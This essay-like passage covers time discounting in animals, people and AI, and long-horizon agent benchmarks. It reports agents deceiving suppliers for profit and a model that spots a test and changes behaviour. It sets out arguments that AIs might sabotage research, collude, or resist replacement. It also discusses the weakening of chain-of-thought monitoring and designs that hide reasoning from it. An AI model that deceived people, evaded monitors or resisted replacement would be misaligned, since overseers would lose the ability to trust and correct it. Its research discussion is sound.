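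A trader could make money from someone whose preferences reverse in this way. On the first day, the hyperbolic discounter would pay up to 1.9 to exchange 100 on day 30 for 120 on day 31. On day 30, the same person would pay up to 4 to change back, ending up with the original 100 less both fees. A designer that wanted its successor to achieve long-term goals would have good reason to remove this tendency.

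### Evidence from pigeons and people

In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green found both the reversal and a defence against it in pigeons. When the birds could have a little grain at once or more grain four seconds later, they took the smaller amount. The researchers then gave them an earlier choice between two options. After a delay, one option led to the same choice and the other led only to the larger reward. As the delay grew longer, the pigeons came to prefer the option that led only to the larger reward.

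In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. With continuous compounding, these correspond to annual interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. An exponential discounter would ask for the same rate each time. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found that 34 of their 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both got shorter.

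Other researchers doubt that such results reveal a hyperbolic curve. Thaler's questions compared waits of very different lengths, and Daniel Read suspected that these differences in length explained the results. In *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001), Read found that people discounted more in total when a period was divided into parts than when it was left whole. Once he allowed for this, he found no sign that they became more patient about periods further in the future.

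Money is also an awkward reward to study, because people can borrow, save, and spend it whenever they like. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger therefore had people divide tedious work between dates, then let them revise the division when the first date arrived. They reported considerable inconsistency over time in choices about work, but very little in choices about money. The people who put off more work were also more likely to want a binding commitment to their original plan. So people do make inconsistent choices over time, at least for unpleasant tasks, but questionnaires about money are an unreliable way to measure this.

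People may also doubt that they will ever get the later reward. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat this doubt as a separate effect, added to any pure preference for having things sooner. It can make a person's effective discount rate fall as the wait gets longer, even if their pure time preference is constant. A researcher who sees only the choices could easily mistake this doubt for impatience.

### A reason to discount hyperbolically

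Doubt about the reward may even explain the shape of the discount curve. Said (2018) points out in *Hyperbolic discounting* that someone with a 60% chance of receiving a reward should value it at 60% of its full worth, so the chance that a reward survives the wait acts as a discount. If the reward faces a known, constant risk of loss, or hazard rate, λ, its chance of surviving to time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), which produces exponential discounting.

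In nature, an animal seldom knows the hazard rate. A competitor may eat the food first, or the animal may die before it can reproduce. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, therefore treated the rate itself as unknown. Suppose that low rates are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean *k*. This gives a rate of λ the probability density (1/*k*)e^(−λ/*k*). To find the average chance of survival, multiply this density by e^(−λ*t*) and integrate over every possible rate, from zero to infinity:

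∫ (1/*k*) e^(−λ/*k*) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = (1/*k*) / (1/*k* + *t*) = 1 / (1 + *kt*).

The result is the hyperbolic formula, but *k* now stands for the average risk of loss per day instead of impatience.

A simpler case shows why the risk appears to fall. Suppose half of all hiding places are unsafe, so that food in them has a 50% chance of disappearing each day, and the other half are safe. After one day, 75% of the food stores remain, and after two days 62.5% do. The first day removes a quarter of the stores, but the second removes only a sixth of what was left, because food that has already lasted a day is more likely to be in a safe place. The exact hyperbola depends on Sozou's choice of distribution, but any uncertainty about a constant hazard rate makes the average risk fall over time.

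### Keeping the caution without the reversals

An agent that reasons like this has no reason to change its mind later. In the earlier example, with *k* at 0.25 a day, suppose the agent has waited 30 days and both rewards are still on offer. Their survival is evidence that the risk is low. In Sozou's model, the expected hazard rate after *s* days of survival is *k*/(1 + *ks*), which here is 0.25/8.5, or about 0.03 a day. The chance that the reward of 120 lasts one more day is 8.5/8.75, or 97%, so it is worth about 117, and the agent waits for it as planned.

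On day 30, the impulsive chooser mistakenly applies a risk of 0.25 a day again, as if the past month had provided no information. If a stranger made a new offer that day of 100 now or 120 tomorrow, taking the 100 might be sensible. Some apparent reversals in questionnaires could be similarly harmless, because people answer the questions about today and next month on the same afternoon, which doesn't show what they would do after waiting a month.

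Sozou's argument therefore gives a reason to discount steeply at first and less steeply later, but not to abandon a plan when nothing has gone wrong. Evolution may have given animals a simple rule based on the remaining delay, which usually works and spares them from tracking what has happened to each promised reward. A machine with a good record of its past could update its estimates instead. Its designer could keep the caution about uncertain rewards without the preference reversals.

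The designer would still have to weigh the risks correctly when deciding how trusting to make its successor. A successor that trusted every promise would lose out to people and machines that break their promises, and one that was too suspicious would never start a project that takes a year.

### The part no designer can remove

A machine with consistent preferences should divide its time between practice and work according to how much time it has. Suppose it can do one unit of work an hour, and each hour of practice beforehand raises its speed by 0.02 units an hour. If it has *H* hours and spends *h* of them practising, it completes (*H* − *h*)(1 + 0.02*h*) units.

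| Hours available | Best time to spend practising | Work completed | Work completed without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 75 | 312.5 | 200 |

A machine with faster hardware still has to divide its time between practising and using what it has learned. If it runs a thousand times as fast, it can do 100,000 hours of work in 100 hours, and by the same formula it should spend just under half of that time practising. If its owners might switch it off or change the task at an unpredictable time, it also has to weigh immediate results against later ones it may never get.

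Unlimited patience would not solve the problem either. If a reward grows by 1% for every day an agent leaves it alone, an agent that has no deadline and gives the future full weight will always find it better to wait another day, so it will never collect anything. Any workable mind needs some rule for when to stop investing.

### Discounting in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the rule is often a single number, the discount factor γ. The program tries to maximise

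*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on. This is exponential discounting, so the factor itself does not cause reversals.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough measure of how many steps ahead the program looks. This horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.99 and a program earns 2 points on every step, it values its future at 200, and multiplying this value by 1 − γ gives back the 2. *Tamping Ramping*, a theoretical study of dopamine signals, finds that 1 − γ times the average value serves the same function as the average reward rate.

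A reward's weight falls gradually with distance, even past the horizon. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight, but one 1,000 steps away has about 0.004%, so the program will all but ignore it. How far ahead the horizon is in time depends on the length of a step. A horizon of 100 steps is less than two minutes if a step is one second, but over three months if a step is a day. A designer that made a mind act in shorter steps would have to raise γ to keep it looking equally far ahead.

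A value of γ very close to 1 also makes learning harder. The total reward over a long future depends on many chance events and later decisions, so a program needs more experience to learn which of its actions made the difference. Short horizons are easier to learn from, which is a reason to give a program more than one horizon.

### Several time scales at once

Brains seem to use several discount factors. The chemical messenger dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that one dopamine circuit behaves much like the standard formula for this difference, which multiplies the new estimate of future reward by the discount factor γ and subtracts the old estimate. When the researchers stimulated the circuit steadily, its response settled below zero. The formula predicts this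 if γ is less than 1, because the two estimates are equal under steady stimulation and only the new one is discounted.

*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* finds that dopamine signals in rats reflect rewards over different time spans in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control action. The signals discount future rewards most slowly in the lower part and fastest in the upper outer part. Animals may need this range of time spans because some actions bring results in less than a second and others, such as hunting, take hours. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice also had different discount rates. A neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell.

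Masset and colleagues also showed that learning at several time scales has computational benefits for artificial agents. One benefit is that the combined value estimates carry information about when a reward will come, which is useful if a deadline suddenly moves. For example, a learner with γ = 0.9 assigns the same value, 0.81, to a reward of 1 in two steps and a reward of 0.9 in one step. A second learner with γ = 0.5 values them at 0.25 and 0.45, so using both estimates distinguishes the two rewards.

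The drawback is that a group of consistent learners can make an inconsistent mind. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) modelled an agent as a collection of small learners, each with its own discount factor γ, and found that the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. In the simplest case, with values of γ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward *t* steps away is the integral of γᵗ, which is 1/(1 + *t*). This is Sozou's calculation with an average over learners instead of risks. Human preference reversals may therefore be partly a side effect of a useful way of learning.

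A designer could probably get the benefit without the side effect, because how a mind learns is separate from how it chooses. It could learn at many time scales, then choose with a single discount factor or an explicit deadline. Some evidence for this comes from video games. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), William Fedus and colleagues found that learning over several horizons often improved a strong game-playing program, and that the gain did not depend on hyperbolic discounting.

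### How language models choose

The language models tested in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) were more patient than people, even though such models learn mostly from human writing. On a standard questionnaire offering choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, the models' estimated discount rate, *k*, was less than 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and about $87 or more to the models.

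However, the models' patience was not very stable. Writing out its reasoning first made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most of the models it covers, including several that reason before answering, did not fit any normal pattern of discounting. Their willingness to wait did not rise steadily as the extra money on offer increased, or fall steadily as the delay grew.

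Models are also trained on text about human discounting, which makes their explanations of their own choices hard to interpret. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum in one week. The model took the earlier sum when it was 17 cents but preferred to wait when it was 16, and described this as a common human pattern that often involves hyperbolic discounting. A single switching point isn't enough to identify hyperbolic discounting, because an exponential discounter who discounts rewards by about 6% a week would make the same choices.

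Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a test with a right answer. An investor who needed money within one to five years could have $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The smaller model from the patience test chose the ten-year payout about half the time, apparently because it was following the order of the options. The size of the payout made almost no difference. Of 30 models, only the leading commercial ones, such as the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 95% to 100% right. The smaller Claude models reached those scores with a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further off.

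The same researchers changed the small model's preferences directly by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, in parts of the network they had found to affect how it weighs time. The strongest useful setting made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times as high, and a slightly stronger one made the model write badly. Nobody can adjust a person's patience this way, but the result suggests that a designer may be able to adjust a successor's without retraining it from scratch. The evidence is preliminary and comes from one small model.

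### Holding on to a goal

A mind can give patient answers on a questionnaire and still lose track of a goal over months of work, a failure researchers call goal drift. METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI systems can finish, but not whether an agent keeps to its goal through thousands of small decisions. In *Technical Report* (2025), all the agents covered tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt, and when something in the environment pushed them towards another goal.

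Newer models are better at keeping to an assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the profit of a simulated investment fund, while messages during the run urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to profit almost perfectly. The researchers then had the newer models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

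Another version of the experiment is closer to the problem of near and distant goals. It told models to reduce emissions for a while, as a step towards something else, and then to switch to profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, most recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable shares, but many kept the environmental shares they had inherited. A successor that takes over its designer's records might pick up the designer's lapses in the same way.

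The best-known long test is a simulated vending machine business. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended below $500. In its shortest run, it treated its stock as delivered when it had not arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. Every model had runs that went wrong. These failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

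Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to its original benchmark, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Agents in the first version did noticeably less each day after about four months, but the best agents in the new one stay equally active all year. By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The leader's total is roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so that a strong human strategy could make, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

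Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. It identified the task as a test, recalled details from the original paper, and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible tricks. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, a score is weaker evidence of how an agent would run a real business if the agent is guessing what the examiner wants.

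Agents can also pursue a goal too single-mindedly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how all three models deceived suppliers to increase their profits. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. Under the agents' instructions, only their final bank balance counted, and they pursued that goal all year at the expense of honesty.

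*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a software company for 500 simulated days, and many of their decisions take weeks to show effects. They start with $1 million. Only three of the 16 models had a run that ended with more than that, and the best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached $12.6 million. A simple program with fixed rules made $15.8 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many settings for the program and reported the best result, whereas each model had three attempts. Every model they tried on a 50-day version lost money, so the length of the task was not the only difficulty.

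*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these simulations, in which one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. It compares five models with a rule-based program that had only the information available to the agents. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan and the program with 211,000, while the other four models finished well below both. In 13 of the 15 runs, wealth grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Changes in stock and in the simulated market may explain some of this slowdown, so it does not prove that the agents got worse.

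The agents failed to use what had happened to make a better plan. One ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including items that had stopped selling and already filled the warehouse. Another tried to send four sites more stock than it had, corrected the error, and made it again five days later. These mistakes did not look much like human impatience. Neither agent was taking a quick reward at the expense of a larger one, so steadier time preferences would not fix the problem.

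Andon Labs has now started a similar test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In December 2026, fifteen of these businesses had each lost between $18 and $503. Few new businesses make a profit straight away, so it is too early to tell whether the agents are investing patiently or failing.

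## Reasons a designer might hold back or keep a limit

A more capable mind could help an agent with any goal it pursues for a long time. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost every sufficiently advanced AI will therefore try to improve itself, unless its makers take specific steps to prevent it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot that finds a better way to search for moves. It will play better in every later game, so even a small improvement can be worth a lot of effort.

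The same reasoning covers irrational habits, such as circular preferences and the preference reversals that a trader could exploit. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could go round in circles for ever, paying for each trip. Competition pushes animals and companies to lose only the weaknesses that some rival already exploits. A machine that examined its own design could also look for weaknesses that no rival has exploited yet.

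Omohundro doubts that a ban on self-modification would work. A system that could not edit its own code might build a successor, a separate program that does the improved thinking.

This argument shows that more ability is useful, but not that it is always worth acquiring. An agent with a task due this evening has no time to redesign itself, and one that can already finish its task has little need to. The argument also assumes that the agent keeps working towards lasting goals, and the agents in the business simulations did so only in part.

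Developers have their own reasons to want better successors. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company directs its research towards recursive improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He does not think that greatly speeding up research is right for the field as a whole, and he believes that no laboratory can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. So a developer can have serious doubts about the race and still take part because its rivals will. A company that has an AI design the next model passes this pressure on through its instructions.

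### A successor as a rival

Omohundro saw a danger for the machine too. A change that subtly altered its goals would spoil its whole future as judged by its present goals, so he expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. The law professor Peter Salib goes further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a designer often should not build a better mind at all, because a more capable AI with different goals threatens the AI that built it just as it would threaten people. His talk of fear and desire can be read as metaphor, since the argument only requires a system that acts as if it had them.

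An AI that makes paper clips might hold back from building a more capable successor. If it tells the successor to collect steel, the successor may take apart the computer its maker runs on. The maker could instead give the successor a copy of the scoring rule that people used to train the maker. But that rule probably gives each system credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, so the successor would be a stronger competitor for the same metal.

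The designer could try to avoid this by having both systems share a single score. Salib thinks even this would fail, because an AI may learn to value something that went along with a high score during training instead of the score itself, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, the original system might value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip, while its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original system would consider it a failure because it cared about bending.

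People, for example, value food and sex for their own sake, not as ways to leave more descendants, and learning about evolution did not change that. Salib also cites an experiment with a program that got rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key let it open more chests. When the researchers tested the program with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

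A designer cannot easily copy learned goals of this kind into a different mind, because it would first have to find them among billions of parameters. Salib concludes that AI designers face much the same alignment problem as human designers, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its maker intended.

Whether a designer holds back depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger, improve AI, and align what it builds. Salib expects the abilities to arrive in that order, because nearly everyone can understand why a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A designer that could recognise the danger and improve AI, but not align the result, would wait. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".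 If alignment were easier than improving AI, designers would have no reason to wait, but people would also find it easy to align AI.

A designer that knows a successor might not share its goal may still build one if it has enough to gain. Suppose the designer could achieve 1 unit of its goal alone, while a successor would achieve *g* units if it shared the goal and nothing if it did not. If *p* is the chance that the successor shares the goal, building it is worthwhile when *p* × *g* is greater than 1. A successor twice as effective as the designer needs only a better-than-even chance of sharing the goal, but one that is 10% more effective needs a chance above about 91%. Small improvements are therefore worth the risk only if they are much less likely to alter the goal, as they may well be. The risk also accumulates, so if each generation has a 99% chance of passing the goal on, the chance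 that it survives a hundred generations is about 37%.

Salib argues that people will probably stop running a model once they have a better one, which gives AIs a further reason to obstruct human research. The same prospect could also give a designer a reason to build its own successor first. If the designer expected to achieve only 0.2 units before people switched it off, building a successor would be worthwhile if the successor had more than about an 18% chance of staying in operation and achieving 1.1 units.

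### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

To make this calculation, the designer needs some idea of what the successor will do, but it cannot work out every action in advance. Fallenstein and Soares point out in MIRI's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that a designer that could do so would already be as intelligent as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

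People can sometimes trust a system they cannot predict. The makers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have foreseen its moves without being as good at chess as it was. But *Vingean reflection*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that knowing how it searched through possible games gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. A designer needs similar reason to believe its successor will pursue the right goal.

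Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a very strict version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their designer acts only on proof, which leads to trouble as follows:

1. The designer takes an action only if it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
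3. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general argument: the successor will do only what it has proved safe, whatever these axioms prove is true, and so everything the successor does will be safe.
4. To use that argument, the designer must prove from its own axioms that whatever they prove is true.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem rules out the last step. It applies to any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms prove "if this statement is provable from the axioms, then it is true" about some statement, they also prove the statement itself. Axioms that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

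The designer can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, because it may be able to prove from its own stronger axioms that the weaker ones are reliable. But that successor could approve only a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. The problem arises even if the successor is no more intelligent than the designer. A designer this strict could not approve an exact copy of itself, or leave a decision until tomorrow and trust itself to make it well.

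Few real designers would insist on proof. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some first results for such agents in *Understanding Trust*. They say one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when it had the chance. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is never motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

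Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at the start, including a response to everything it might ever observe. If the agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by modifying itself later. But no powerful agent could plan like this in practice, and such an agent never really has to trust a later self, because it has already made every decision.

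A more realistic agent makes each decision when the situation arises, and may then have good reason to distrust itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that its other choice is probably red, it will choose red too, although it would do better to change itself into an agent that always chooses green. The researchers can show that such an agent won't want to modify itself, but only by assuming that it never falls into traps like this one, an assumption they call unjustifiable. Their work removes one argument that trust is impossible, but it doesn't yet explain when a designer should trust its successor.

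AI developers rely mostly on tests, and an AI designer could do the same with the modified copies that Sotala imagines. But a successor that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, as Claude Fable 5.2's suspicions on Vending-Bench 2 suggest.

### Copies, indifference and instructions

Because an AI is software, it could preserve its goals without understanding them by copying its whole mind. A million exact copies would have the designer's learned goals and could work in parallel. Salib replies that if the original values the metal it bends itself, each copy will value the metal that it bends itself, and they will compete. He thinks such goals are likely, since training usually rewards a system for its own work. Copies that cared about a result in the world, such as the total number of paper clips, could cooperate, but large groups tend to behave in ways their members did not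 intend.

Running a trained mind on faster hardware would not change the mind itself. Salib accepts that this carries relatively little risk, although a mind that ran much faster would face different opportunities and might develop new priorities.

Changes to the design itself are harder to judge. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler tentatively argue that current models get their behaviour mostly from their training data, and that most improvements to training methods so far have been neutral with respect to values. If so, a designer could train a better kind of network on the same data and expect broadly similar goals. Salib's example of bending and casting suggests the opposite, because the better learner finds a new strategy and comes to value it. Both could be right, since a successor might share most of its designer's manners and opinions but pursue different goals when the stakes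 were high.

A cautious designer would therefore probably start with more copies, faster chips and more storage. Those changes would remove human limits on speed, lifespan and memory capacity. They would leave limits that come from how a mind represents things or reasons, such as interference between similar memories. Removing those would mean altering the mind whose goals the designer was trying to preserve.

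Other designers may not care what their successors want. An AI may have no lasting goals, or may have them and not mind being replaced by something different. Even if nine in ten designers refused to build a successor, the tenth could go ahead, and later minds would descend from it. Salib answers that AIs might agree to hold back more easily than people can. They could show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and at first there might be only a few systems capable of the work. The AIs might even sabotage human research by adding errors to data and code. But people would keep building new systems, and each one would have to join the agreement.

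The simplest reply is that the designer may be following instructions. Salib limits his argument to AIs that act on their own goals and excludes tools that people use to improve AI. When a company tells an AI to help build a better model, the AI treats this as a task, and the company has to decide whether to trust the result. According to Fortune (2026), AI agents at OpenAI now do much of the troubleshooting that researchers once needed colleagues for, but people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

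Recent experience fits poorly with Salib's prediction. In 2024, Salib wrote that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Newer systems contribute a good deal to that research, and they have not halted progress. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This is little evidence of how an AI with strong goals of its own and the freedom to refuse would act. But for the AI designers that companies are now trying to build, instructions seem likely to matter more than fear of a rival.

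### Thinking in words

A designer that cannot predict how its successor will behave has a reason to make the successor easier to check, even if this makes it less capable. For example, the designer could keep the successor's reasoning in readable language.

Reasoning models do part of their work in written intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and a calculation can go up the stack only once between one written word and the next. To send a result from the top layer through the stack again, an ordinary model has to write it down as a word. Current designs therefore have to put their reasoning into words when a task is hard enough, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains.

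A word can carry only a small part of the model's internal state. If a model chooses from 100,000 words and word fragments, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. Its internal state at that point might consist of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. This ratio overstates the loss, because many of those bits are noise or repetition, and attention lets the model look back at parts of its earlier internal states as well as at the words. But choosing a word still commits the model to one continuation, when its internal state may have held several.

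In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta fed a small model's final internal state straight back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. On logic puzzles that required a search through many possibilities, the model got 97% right, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in writing. The researchers found signs that it was keeping several possible next steps open at once. On school mathematics problems, however, it got about 34% right, compared with 43% when it reasoned in writing.

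A model can also send each word through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. A network with 100 layers can carry out about 100 steps in a row between words, and four passes raise this to about 400. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* describes Huginn, the deepest of these "looped" models in the research literature. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with up to 32 passes and could run with 64. Extra passes improved its results on reasoning tests, in some cases greatly.

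Commercial developers have used looping more modestly. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige 4.2, a looped model, found two passes to be the best compromise, because more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower and more expensive. Another design saves computing power by using extra passes only for difficult words. So far, reasoning without words has brought gains on some tasks, but they are not large or general enough that a designer would have to give up readable reasoning to build a more capable mind.

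### What readable reasoning is worth

If a model reasons in words, its makers can see some of how it reached an answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains that deception and unintended goals are hard to detect without seeing this reasoning. A model may do what its tests require because it has the right goal or because it has worked out that it is being tested. Its behavior can look the same in either case, even when its written reasoning is quite different.

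A designer might keep a successor's reasoning readable because this would give it evidence it otherwise lacks when deciding whether to trust the successor. It might also want the successor to work with people, or with AI systems built differently, that could not interpret the successor's internal states. Exact copies of the successor would need words less, because they could in principle exchange those states directly.

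However, written reasoning is not a complete record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that when a model is asked to think aloud, training may have shaped the result to look helpful and harmless, as it shapes any other output. The reasoning of reasoning models is more informative because they have learned to use the text to solve problems. Pachocki adds that if developers reward only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model from users mainly because showing it would have created pressure to make it look presentable.

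This kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some safety researchers blamed Astra's design after a report that it uses looping, but Pachocki replied that the growing difficulty does not depend on such changes (Fortune, 2026). *An Alien Mind* gives other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also better at controlling what they write while reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess that Astra makes only three or four passes, and Raschka considers looping a very small change.

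If Pachocki is right, a designer could lose readable reasoning just by making its successor more capable. Keeping it would take deliberate effort, perhaps by training the successor to write out more than it needs to. A designer might prefer to read the successor's internal states directly, and OpenAI is working on monitors that do this. If such monitors became reliable, a designer would lose its main reason to keep the successor thinking in words. Until then, the choice would depend on how much the designer wanted to check and how much ability it had to give up. A designer concerned only with the next test score would probably give up readability.

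### Limits that people impose

People may require an AI designer to keep some limits. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), Pachocki has mentioned making models reason more verbosely as one way to keep them monitorable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies publish a policy on designs that would allow much more hidden reasoning. It suggests judging these designs by "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of steps a system can take without putting anything into readable words. Developers can calculate this from a design before training, so an AI designer could have to meet a fixed limit from the start.

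The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report to the EU's AI Office on how well they can monitor a model's reasoning. Reporting this does not oblige them to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki wants governments or independent auditors to go further and enforce safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues to scale up.

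An AI that designed a successor under rules like these might keep the successor's reasoning readable only because it had to. If Omohundro is right, it might even look for a design that followed the rules but did most of its thinking outside the readable reasoning. To find out what the designer preferred, researchers could give it the same task with and without the rules and compare the minds it built.

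## What AI systems do when they design AI systems

Several teams have let AI do most of the work of designing parts of other AI systems. These trials are the closest thing to a direct test of what an AI designer would build. But people set the tasks and most or all of the scoring, so the trials are much better evidence of what AI designers can do than of what they would choose to build.

### The search loop

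An architecture search repeats five steps:

1. Propose a design, usually by changing an earlier one.
2. Build it and train it, often at a small size to save money.
3. Score it on a fixed set of tests.
4. Keep the best designs and a record of the failures.
5. Use both to propose the next design.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran an early search of this kind at Google, described in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One network, the controller, chose the settings of another, such as the size of the filters in each layer. The second network learned to classify small photographs, and the controller got a reward based on that network's accuracy. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI) at once. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, slightly fewer than the best comparable human design. The method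 also produced a memory cell, the part of an older kind of language network that carries information from one word to the next. This cell outperformed the standard human-designed one.

The controller could only combine parts that Zoph and Le had listed in advance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, got rid of the list by having language models write the code for each new network. In their system, ASI-Arch, one AI agent proposes and programs a design, another trains it and fixes errors, and a third compares the result with similar designs to work out which change made the difference. The system also has access to about 150 notes on ideas from human research papers.

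ASI-Arch worked on a memory problem. An ordinary transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead uses a fixed-size store, which the network updates after every word. This needs much less computation for long texts, but new information can interfere with old. In effect, engineers have given these networks a small working memory to save computing power.

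The search started from DeltaNet, a human design with a store of this kind. It ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the new designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 reached state-of-the-art results, and then trained five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $40,000 to rent at $2 an hour.

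The best design averaged 52.0% on the final tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed model in the comparison. It led DeltaNet by 1.5 points on the tests used during the search, but by only a quarter of a point on six new ones. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40% more memory.

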